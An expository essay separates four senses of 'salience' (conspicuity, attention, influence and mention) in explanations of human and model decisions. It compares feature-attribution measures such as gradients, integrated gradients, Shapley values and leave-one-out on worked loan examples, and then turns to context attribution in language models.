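# Defining and measuring salience in explanations of model and human decisions

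## What does it mean to call an input "salient"?

People who explain decisions use "salient" to describe something that stands out or something that matters more than other things. The decision may be a doctor's diagnosis, a voter's choice, or the label that a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) gives to a photograph. Each depends on several inputs, or features, and explaining the decision often means picking out some of them as salient. Researchers in vision science, psychology, political science, economics and machine learning all do this, but they do not all mean the same thing by "salient".

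Suppose a lender refuses a loan application that lists the applicant's income, debt, postcode and guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant cannot). Asking which of these four features was salient could mean asking which one stood out on the page, which one the lender attended to, which one changed the decision, or which one the lender later gave as the reason.

The answers can all differ. Suppose the postcode stands out on the form because it is printed in large red type and everything else is in small grey type. The lender spends most of her time on the income, because the applicant is self-employed and his accounts are complicated. She finds that the income is fine, but then recognises the guarantor as a man who defaulted on his own loan last year, and refuses. She would have lent the money with a solvent guarantor, despite the applicant's existing debt. But in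 her letter she gives the reason as "existing debt", because that phrase is in the bank's template.

Four terms distinguish these answers. *Conspicuity* is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings, regardless of its bearing on the decision. *Attention* is the selection of some information for further processing while someone is deciding. *Influence* is how much the decision depends on an input, as measured by a stated comparison between inputs (for example, this guarantor against a solvent one). *Mention* is what the decision maker names afterwards. All four probably often apply to the same feature, which may be why people have used a single word for them. For example, a lender would notice an enormous debt in bold type, keep attending to it, base the decision on it and cite it in the letter.

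### How one word came to cover four things

The phrase "saliency map" comes from the study of vision. Koch and Ullman (1984), in *Selecting One Among the Many*, asked how a visual system could choose which part of a scene to process next without first understanding the scene. They proposed that early vision keeps separate maps for simple properties such as colour, orientation and direction of movement. Each map records how much a location differs from its neighbours, so a red blob among green blobs scores higher than a red blob among other red ones. The saliency map combines these scores into a single measure of how conspicuous each location is. Another network then finds the most conspicuous location and passes its properties on for closer analysis.

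Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, give the example of a red dinner jacket in a room of black tuxedos. The jacket attracts attention quickly and involuntarily, regardless of the viewer's task. It would not stand out if everyone else wore red, which is why they stress contrast with the surroundings over the absolute strength of a colour or light. In models of this kind, attention visits locations in descending order of saliency, and the system suppresses each location after a visit so that attention can move to the next.

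Newer programs learn such maps from recordings of gaze. Li and Camerer (2021), in *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games*, use one called the Salience Attentive Model, which was trained on where people look in the first few seconds of free viewing. It scores 0.88 at predicting gaze, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using one group's gaze to predict another's scores 0.92, so the model has little room to improve. A saliency map in this sense predicts where people will look, and they need not be making a decision.

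Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the phrase differently, for a map that ranks a photograph's pixels by their influence on a network's score for a given class. Their network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes by giving each class a score. They computed the map with a gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel. High values mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most.

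Both sorts of map look like a heat map laid over a picture, so they are easy to confuse. The vision scientist's conspicuity map depends on the picture and on how people in general see, while the influence map of Simonyan and colleagues depends on the picture and on the particular network and class. A photograph of a dog beside a cat has one conspicuity map but two influence maps, one for the "dog" score and one for the "cat" score, and retraining the network may change both influence maps. Researchers can check a conspicuity map by recording where people look, and an influence map by altering pixels and measuring how the score changes.

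Simonyan and colleagues expected influential pixels to lie on the object, and they used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. With five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. That is respectable for a network trained without any data on object positions. They warned that a map might mark only the most discriminative part of an object, so they had to use colour to extend the marked area to the rest. The pixels that influence a correct classification can therefore leave out much of the object a person would see.

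In *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues define salience as "the influence a factor has on a decision". Their factors are things a person can name, such as whether an obstacle blocks the way, and they measure the influence of each with a cognitive model that imitates the decision maker. The definition is clear, but they also say that a more influential factor was more salient at the time of the decision, and they describe pixel maps as a picture of what an agent "pays attention to". These remarks are about attention, and it would take evidence, not just a definition, to establish that the decision maker attended to what influenced the decision.

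Political scientists have also confused influence with mention. They used "salience" for an issue's influence on a person's vote, but measured it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the nation, which captures mention. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objected that an issue can be important without being a problem. A voter may care a great deal about national defence but never mention it because they are content with the state of it. Wlezien found that, in American polls from 1973 to 2000, people named the economy more often when it weakened, so at least some of the movement in the answers reflected the state of the economy and not its weight in anyone's vote.

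Moniz and Wlezien observe that political scientists use "salience" sometimes for importance and sometimes for attention. Jenke and Munger (2022), in *Attention distribution as a measure of issue salience*, define it as the relative importance of issues in a voter's mind and propose to measure it by how voters distribute their attention. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, conclude that the importance people claim for an issue plays an insignificant role in how they vote. If they are right, rewording the old survey question would not have made it a good guide to influence.

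Linguists don't agree on what salience means either. Boswijk (2022), in *The salient elephant in the room*, reviewed 107 works on salience in language and discarded 32 because they neither defined nor described it. Among the rest, some writers call features of speech salient when they are rare and therefore surprising, and others when they are common and therefore easy to process.

Van Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007), in *The validity of attribute-importance measurement*, give a reason to think this untidy vocabulary does real damage. They reviewed the ten most common methods of measuring how important an attribute is to people and found that the results did not agree. When they grouped the methods by the dimension of importance they measure, methods within a group did agree. Much of the apparent conflict had come from treating measures of different dimensions as if they measured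 the same thing.

### Distinctions behind the measurements

People don't always attend to what is most conspicuous, because their purposes also direct their attention. Psychologists call attention *stimulus-driven* when the properties of the stimulus attract it, and *goal-driven* when the viewer's task directs it. Li and Camerer illustrate the difference with Yarbus's classic 1967 study, which showed people a painting of figures in a room. Some viewers looked freely, some had to estimate the figures' ages, and some had to judge their material circumstances. The three groups looked at somewhat different parts of the painting. But the free viewers and those estimating ages looked at faces in much the same way, so we can't tell just from seeing someone look at a face whether the stimulus or a task drew their attention. Some researchers also doubt that the division is sharp. A person who has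 often attended to a feature tends to attend to it again, and this habit is neither a property of the stimulus nor part of pursuing a current goal. For example, a lender who has read ten thousand forms may look at the debt line first out of habit.

Conspicuity can also affect the decision. In one experiment, Li and Camerer asked people to choose the more valuable of two sets of fruit on a screen, after assigning the values so that conspicuity did not predict them. Under time pressure, people sometimes chose the more conspicuous set even though it was worth less. Another experiment used a map that the economist Thomas Schelling had drawn for a puzzle about coordination. Sixty-one students each picked a meeting place and earned a dollar if they matched. The bridge, which the Salience Attentive Model rates as highly conspicuous, was chosen by 59% of them. Another 25% chose a spot marked "x",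 though the model gives it almost no conspicuity; Li and Camerer suggest that an x on a map reminds people of buried treasure. When other people chose from a written list of the same places, without a map, 5% chose the bridge and 49% chose the x. People who saw the map therefore chose the bridge largely because of how it looked, while the x seems to have been chosen for its meaning.

Practice may reduce how much a display's appearance affects where people look. In the repeated-choice experiment in *Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements*, as people made more choices, their preferences affected their eye movements more and the display format affected them less. One might therefore expect a form's layout to have less effect on where a professional lender looks.

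Boksem, Fattobene and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this in *Loan officers' decision strategies*, a preliminary conference paper. They asked 42 loan officers at a major Dutch bank to make 30 decisions each, every time picking the more creditworthy of two companies described by financial and other indicators. The researchers collected *outcome evidence*, meaning the choices and how they varied with the indicators, and *process evidence*, meaning traces of the decision as it was being made, in this case eye movements.

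The researchers inferred from the choices alone that 62% of the officers weighted all the indicators by importance and added them up. Another 21% added them up with equal weights, and 14% went by the most important indicator on which the two companies differed. The eye movements broadly supported these inferences. They also showed, as the choices could not, that where the officers looked depended more on an indicator's position on the screen than on its importance. Using the weights to predict where the officers looked first would therefore often have given the wrong answer. The gaze record alone would not have revealed the weights either, since two officers can read the same line for the same length of time and use it differently.

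Explanations can also be *local*, concerning one decision, or *global*, concerning a general policy. "The lender refused this application because of the guarantor" is local, while "debt matters most to this lender" is global, and both can be true of the same lender. A feature can even be decisive in the policy but make no difference to a particular decision. If the lender refuses everyone below a certain income, income matters a great deal across a year of applications, but a few thousand more or less wouldn't change her decision on an applicant far above the line. Somers's group takes the local view. Their companion abstract, *Cognitively-Inspired Salience Computation for Intelligent Agents*, defines salience as influence on "a given decision". Simonyan and colleagues worked at both levels. Their saliency map applies to one photograph, but they also generated artificial images that maximize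 a class score, to show what the network had learned about that class in general.

Every claim of influence rests on a comparison with a *counterfactual*, a case that did not occur. The lender would have approved the loan with a solvent guarantor, so compared with that case, the actual guarantor changed her decision. But she might also have refused with no guarantor at all, and by that comparison his name on the form made no difference. For the same form and lender, his influence is large or nil depending on the alternative. Researchers studying neural networks must also choose an alternative. Simonyan and colleagues in effect compare a photograph with an almost identical one, while others alter a whole region of the image and compare the new output with the old. The two comparisons may rank the regions differently.

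### Why the choice of meaning matters

An applicant who reads "existing debt" in his letter may spend a year paying down the debt, apply again with the same guarantor, and fail again. He needed to know which inputs influenced the decision, especially those he could change, but the letter only mentioned his debt. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it matches what produced the decision. This one was not faithful, although the lender may have written it in good faith.

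Some evidence suggests that judgements about loans go wrong in this way. In *The Role of Emotions and Imagery in Financial Decision-Making*, Hamelin, Ferm and colleagues (2025) added pictures to hypothetical loan applications and recorded the eye movements and skin responses of people with some business training. Men were more likely to approve an application with a positive picture, and the researchers concluded that emotion had taken precedence over the financial data. They also report that emotional responses did not match what people said about themselves. The self-reports came from a second study with 320 participants, so this is weaker evidence than observing one person give the wrong reason for a particular decision. Still, an applicant whose refusal letter discussed only income and debt would not learn about the picture.

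Someone redesigning the form should care about conspicuity, and a manager who wants the lender to stop overlooking things should care about attention. An inspector who suspects her of rejecting people because of where they live needs to know about influence, and should not accept evidence about attention instead. Eye-tracking records showing that she spent almost no time on the postcode would not clear her, because a postcode takes only a glance to read.

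## In how many ways can an input influence a decision?

An inspector who wants to know whether the postcode influenced a loan decision has to choose how to measure influence. Researchers commonly use at least seven measures, which can give completely different results for the same decision, even when the decision rule can be written in one line. All seven treat the decision maker as a function F that takes the features x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and returns a number, such as a credit score, or 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". Most also need a *baseline*, x′, a reference input to compare with the actual one, such as an average applicant or a blank form.

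### Measures based on slopes

The simplest measure is the gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues used to make their influence maps:

gradient of feature i = ∂F/∂xᵢ, taken at the actual input x

This is the slope of the output as feature i changes and the others stay fixed, so it shows how much a slight change in i would affect the output. Words are harder to handle because a language model represents each one as a long list of numbers. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a word's influence as the largest shift that a small change of fixed size to those numbers could cause in a chosen aspect of the output.

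A large change to an input may alter a decision even when a slight change would not. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. A lender might score income this way, with a ceiling above which extra income adds nothing to the score. For an applicant above the ceiling, income would have a gradient of zero even if it was the only thing in her favor. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, raise the same objection to using gradients on language models.

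Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

gradient times input = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

If the rule is a weighted sum, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the sum. For any other rule, it is what the feature would add if the slope at the actual input stayed the same all the way down to zero. It doesn't help with the income ceiling, since 2 × 0 is still 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed *integrated gradients*, which average the slope over the whole journey from the baseline to the actual input:

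IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. In the ceiling example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The features' scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*, so the measure divides the change in output from the baseline among the features. In practice, a computer adds up gradients at a series of points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′).

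### Measures based on taking inputs away

A more direct approach is to replace one feature and see what happens:

removal effect = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Removing a feature from the input shows what difference its actual value made, given everything else in the input. "Removal" is a little misleading, because most programs can't run with a gap in the input, so something has to fill it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) describes a large family of methods that share this idea. The methods differ in how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence.

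When the output is a decision and not a score, researchers can count how often it changes. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, use two such counts to check what language models say about their own decisions. They run each altered input T times and calculate:

necessity score = (1/T) × number of runs where F(x with only feature i changed) ≠ F(x)

sufficiency score = (1/T) × number of runs where F(x with only feature i kept) = F(x)

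The necessity score shows whether the decision required this feature, and the sufficiency score shows whether the feature alone could have produced the decision.

Other researchers use the same words for different quantities. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the necessity of a factor as the proportion of cases with a given outcome in which the factor is present. If every refused applicant had a telephone number, having one would be perfectly necessary for refusal by this definition, even if changing it had no effect on the decision. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) counts a set of features as necessary only if the output falls to about its baseline level without them, which is a stricter test than requiring the output to change.

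The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to share the proceeds of cooperation among players. To apply it to a decision, start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. Note how far the output moves when feature i takes its turn, then average that movement over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

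The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Shapley values are also complete, so they sum to the difference between v with every feature present and v with none. Watson and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no decision, v(S) measures how sufficient S is, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount that feature adds to the sufficiency of those already present.

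With 20 features there are more than a million sets to try, so people usually estimate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random features removed, such as a text with words missing or a photograph with patches greyed out. It runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results. The weights in that sum are the attributions. The sum is a surrogate model, a simple imitation of the real one that should be accurate for similar inputs but may fail on others. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that could tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

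*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. One of them, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does but changes how much each copy of the input counts. A copy with k of its n features switched on gets the weight (n − 1) / [(n choose k) × k × (n − k)], which is greatest when nearly all or nearly none of the features are on. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the fitted attributions are the Shapley values.

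### One approval under two rules

Suppose a = 1 means that a loan applicant owns a house and b = 1 means that she has a solvent guarantor. She has both, and the lender approves her loan. The baseline is an applicant with neither, so a = b = 0. The lender might follow an OR rule, F = a + b − ab, which approves anyone with at least one of the two, or an AND rule, F = ab, which requires both. Under either rule, the applicant gets the loan and the baseline applicant does not. The scores for the house are below, and those for the guarantor are the same because each rule treats the two alike.

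| Measure | OR rule: F = a + b − ab | AND rule: F = ab |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Removal effect | 0 | 1 |
| Necessity score | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency score | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Under the OR rule, the slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when b = 1. Removing the house changes nothing because the guarantor is enough, so the removal effect and the necessity score are also 0. But the house would have been enough without the guarantor, so its sufficiency score is 1. Under the AND rule, the slope is b, which is 1. The loan would be refused without the house, and the house alone would not be enough to get it.

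The Shapley value averages over the two orders. Under the OR rule, the house changes the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second. Under the AND rule, the two values swap, so the average is ½ under both rules. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line from the baseline, where a and b both equal α. The slope is 1 − α under the OR rule and α under the AND rule, and both average to ½.

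Removal, necessity and the gradient all miss features that can substitute for each other. If an OR lender accepts either a house or a guarantor, removing just one from an applicant who has both changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, even though she would get no loan without at least one of them. Sufficiency scores miss features that only work together, so they give zero to both the house and the guarantor when an AND lender requires both. Shapley values and integrated gradients avoid these misleading zeros, but they are the same for both rules, although the applicant can lose her guarantor and still get the loan only under the OR rule.

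Testing features in sets shows the difference between the OR and AND rules. Under the OR rule, the house alone is sufficient, but the smallest necessary set is the house and guarantor together. Under the AND rule, the house alone is necessary, but the smallest sufficient set is the house and guarantor together. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* recommends looking for a small set that is both sufficient and necessary, which guards against missing important features. But in this case that set is the house and guarantor under both rules, so it would be better to report the smallest sufficient set and the smallest necessary set separately. The drawback of testing sets is that their number doubles with every feature added.

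The gradients in the table also depend on which formula is used for F. An applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't, so the lender's policy only determines F when a and b are 0 or 1. The formula a²b² describes the AND rule as well as ab does, but its gradient at the actual input is 2 instead of 1. Gradients are more informative when intermediate values are meaningful, as they are for income or pixel brightness.

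Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the two features play identical parts, but they don't always agree. Suppose a lender offers either the amount an applicant's income supports or the value of her house, whichever is less. Her income supports 100,000, her house is worth 300,000, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients attribute the whole loan to income, because income is the limit at every point on the straight line from the baseline to her values. The Shapley values are 50,000 each, because the loan stays at zero until both features are in place. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example as min(x₁, x₂), call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

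Researchers have tried to settle such choices by listing desirable properties, or axioms, and proving that only one method has them all. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients are unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer several new lists of axioms instead. The Shapley value is unique once someone has chosen v(S), but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that people choose it in many ways and get very different results.

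An input's influence also depends on whether the output is a score or a decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) describes a rule that approves when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. If both features are 1, x₁ contributes 4.5 times as much to the score as x₂. But setting either feature to 0 reverses the decision, so both are equally necessary to it.

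Mothilal and Tan also found this kind of disagreement in models trained on real data. They took a German credit dataset with 20 features, ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, and searched for altered applications that would reverse the model's decision. When the search could change only one of the three top-ranked features, it succeeded less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. When it could change everything except those three, it nearly always succeeded. The second search had the advantage of changing 17 features at once instead of one, and individually, higher-ranked features did tend to be more necessary. Still, an applicant who used the top of the list as advice on what to change would often have failed to reverse the decision.

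A complete method can give a feature an attribution of zero even when a small change to that feature would change the score. Take a score F = x(2 − x) with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The score is 0 at both values, so completeness forces the attribution to be 0, but the slope at x = 2 is −2, so a small increase in x would lower the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are both complete and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a rule simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such attributions cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the output would respond to changes near the actual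 input. This is a worst-case result, and the attributions may be a good guide to a particular model, but the paper also reports failures on average across eight standard datasets. It mentions a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that isn't valid in general.

### When one input copies another

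Suppose a program's rule is F = x₁, and a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁. For example, x₁ could record whether the land registry lists the applicant as a homeowner, and x₂ whether the applicant ticks a box saying they own a home. Half of all applicants own a home. The program never reads x₂, but whether x₂ gets any credit depends on how one fills in the missing features when calculating v(S).

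Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare two ways of doing this. One is to *condition* on the data, averaging the output over applicants who share the known features. The other is to *intervene* on the inputs, setting the known features by hand and drawing the rest from the whole population, whether or not they fit together. For an applicant who owns a home, v(S) is:

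| Known features | Conditioning on the data | Intervening on the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, a ticked box reveals that the applicant owns a home, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1. x₂ therefore contributes ½ if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to ¼. x₁ also averages ¼, so the two inputs get equal credit. With intervention, setting x₂ never changes the output, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full ½.

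Janzing and colleagues argue for intervening. A program's inputs cause its output, and to find out what a cause does, we set it and watch the result, leaving the other inputs as they would have been. It doesn't matter how home ownership and box-ticking are related in the world, because the question is about the program. Sundararajan and Najmi add that conditioning could mislead someone checking a program for fairness, who might see credit going to a forbidden feature and wrongly conclude that the program used it. Their diabetes model did not use seven of its ten features, but conditioning still gave those seven non-zero scores. They also found that if an individual's value for every feature is unique in the data, conditioning on any one feature leaves only that individual, so every feature gets an equal share of the credit whatever rule the program follows.

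The main objection to intervening is that it tests the program on impossible inputs. In the copied-feature example, it includes applicants whose box disagrees with the registry, who do not exist. A real program might behave strangely on a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment, and that behaviour would affect everyone else's attributions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes serious difficulties with both intervening and conditioning, since conditioning avoids impossible inputs but requires a further model of how the features are related.

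Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they tested both methods on two problems. First they trained a model to predict whether borrowers on a lending site would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the ranking from intervention. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model like theirs, a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the change in the score from setting that feature to its average. But that ranking is still the useful one here, because an applicant who wants a loan needs to know what would change this model's prediction.

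Chen and colleagues also tried to find which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model they trained tended to rely on one gene from a group of correlated ones. Conditioning spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40. This matters to a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who cares about the disease and not about which of several similar genes the model used. Chen and colleagues found that training a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes also helped.

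If influence means how much a program's output depends on an input, intervening is the better choice, because changing x₂ alone cannot alter the output. Conditioning measures what x₂ reveals about the output, which can also be useful. For example, a program might never read an applicant's ethnicity but read a postcode that closely tracks it. Intervention would give ethnicity a score of zero, correctly showing that the program doesn't use it as an input, while conditioning could reveal that ethnicity and the output are related.

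Readers of a SHAP score need to find out whether it was computed by conditioning or by intervening. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning but, because conditional averages are hard to calculate, estimated them by treating the features as independent, which amounts to intervening. Janzing and colleagues think intervening is the right approach in its own right, not just an approximation. Researchers still disagree. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditioning as standard and sets the alternative aside.

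"Interventional" has a second meaning. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses it for interventions on the features in the world, such as giving someone a higher income and letting the consequences follow. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) likewise uses knowledge of how the features cause one another. The copied feature's score then depends on the direction of causation. If x₁ causes x₂, changing x₂ doesn't affect x₁, so x₂ gets no credit. If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ changes x₁ and therefore the output, so the two features split the credit.

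When features are correlated, training on the same data can produce models that rank them differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining it with different random numbers can make income the top feature about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also give a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same across retraining and put every feature in order. One can average over many models, but some features will then tie. Each model's ranking may still be accurate for that model, so "income matters most" can be true of the program a bank uses today but not of the one it trains next month on the same records.

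### The choice of baseline

As with the guarantor in the earlier loan example, the influence of a numerical feature depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a lender's score is income minus debt, in thousands, so an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 30. For a weighted sum like this, the removal effect, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a single baseline all equal the feature's weight times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the difference between its actual and baseline values. For a given applicant, only the choice of baseline can therefore change the result.

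Compared with a blank form, where both features are 0, income contributes +40 and debt −10. Compared with an average applicant who has an income of 50 and a debt of 5, income contributes −10 and debt −5. Compared with a neighbour who was approved with an income of 40 and a debt of 4, income contributes nothing and debt −6. So, depending on the comparison, the applicant's income helps her application, hurts it more than her debt does, or has no effect.

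A baseline of zero is often not neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If a dataset records men as 0 and women as 1, an all-zero baseline represents a man, and swapping the codes would change the attributions. An average baseline avoids this but gives anyone of average height a score of zero for height. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it should be near zero. A black pixel then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its integrated gradient is zero, even if it belongs to a black cat the network has recognised.

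One way to avoid depending on a single baseline is to use many. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that averaging the Shapley values from every baseline in a dataset gives the interventional Shapley value. This still compares an applicant with everyone in the dataset, and a refused applicant may only care how she differs from people who were approved. Watson and colleagues similarly say that an applicant is probably more interested in why her credit score is below 700 than in why it is exactly what it is.

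Necessity scores also depend on what replaces the feature. Pawar and colleagues asked language models to rate the risk in prompts and to name the features that mattered most. Replacing the first-named feature with something very different gave an average necessity score of 0.706, while replacing it with another example of the same kind of risk gave 0.311. A mild change is less likely to alter a rating, so the lower score doesn't show that the feature mattered less.

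### One decision or a whole policy

To measure a feature's global influence, meaning its influence on the policy as a whole, one can average the size of its removal effect over many cases:

global influence = average over all cases of |F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced)|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so that a feature which helps some applicants and harms others doesn't average out to nothing.

If only 10% of applicants to the lender with the OR rule have a solvent guarantor, owning a house makes no difference to the decision for those applicants but determines it for the other 90%. If "replacing" the feature means switching between owning and not owning a house, its global influence, averaged over all applicants, is 0.9, though its influence on the applicant who has both a house and a guarantor is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can also matter locally but not globally.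 For example, a conviction for fraud may decide one application but have little global influence because so few applicants have one.

Global influence also depends on who applies. If 90% of applicants had a solvent guarantor, the house's global influence would fall to 0.1, even though the lender's rule was the same. A report that home ownership has become less important to a bank may therefore reflect a change in its applicants rather than its policy.

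"The most influential feature" therefore has no definite meaning until someone states which features change, what replaces them, what output they affect, and for which applicant or group of applicants. For example, one could claim that giving the applicant who scores 30 the approved neighbour's debt would raise her score by 6, while giving her the neighbour's income would not change it. Anyone with access to the program can check that by running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a similar approach because, once the question is precise, running the model many times can answer it better than many more complicated methods.

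## How is influence measured in neural networks, and how are the measurements checked?

One way to measure an input's influence is to change it and run the program again. This is simple for a form with four boxes, but a photograph may have 50,000 pixels, and a language model (a network that writes text one piece at a time) may read hundreds of sentences before it answers. To measure influence in networks with such large inputs, researchers have to choose which output to explain, how to divide up the input, what to put in place of the parts they remove, and how many times to run the network.

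### Setting up a measurement

Suppose a bank's language model reads a file on a loan applicant and writes a short recommendation that ends with the word "refuse". We could explain the probability of that word or of the whole recommendation, and the results may differ. For example, a sentence about the applicant's guarantor might strongly affect the word "refuse" but hardly affect the rest of the text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this choice among the main difficulties of attribution in language models, along with the choice of input units, which range from tokens (words or fragments of words) through sentences to whole documents. Small units locate influence more precisely, but removing a single token may change little because the model can infer it from the surrounding words.

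A common measure is the removal effect, applied to the logarithm of a probability. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) writes it as:

sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

*Leave-one-out* attribution scores a sentence in a file by how much removing it lowers the log probability of the model's response to a question. If removing the sentence halves the probability of the response, its score is log 2, or about 0.69.

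Leave-one-out runs the model once for each sentence it removes, and all the runs must be repeated for every new response. A gradient method scores every token in a single backward pass, which works back through the network from the output to the inputs. Liu and colleagues timed a backward pass at 0.027 seconds on one graphics card and a forward pass at 0.069 seconds. At those speeds, leaving out each of 300 sentences in turn would take about 21 seconds, while computing a gradient with one forward and one backward pass would take about a tenth of a second. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and computing one requires access to the network's internals. Leave-one-out needs only the probabilities that the model gives to its text, and it measures the effect of a change that someone could actually make.

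Researchers have found ways to estimate leave-one-out scores with less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a model to predict the effect of removing each token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores to within an error ε. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The guarantee requires the model to be stable in a certain sense, and experiments suggest that this is compatible with modern language models. The estimates were accurate on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta.

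### Leaving out parts of a document

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite (2024) leaves out many sentences at once, much as LIME does with words. According to *SelfCite* (2025), it predicts the probability of the original response with a weighted sum based on which sentences were present, using a fitting method that sets most of the weights to zero.

Redundant information is a problem for all these methods. If two documents in the applicant's file report the guarantor's default, leaving out one changes little, just as taking away the house changed nothing for the lender who accepted either a house or a guarantor. The model may also have learned a fact in training and be able to write the same sentence without any document.

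*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how much this matters in systems that search for passages and give them to a language model along with a question. It measured how well each method could tell whether a claim came from the passages or from what the model already knew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. Removing all the passages together scored somewhat better, between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, tested on one model with 64 runs for each claim, scored 0.507, which is indistinguishable from chance. Its random deletions sometimes remove both copies of a fact, but its weighted sum can't represent that either copy is enough. Deleting text from the prompt also doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

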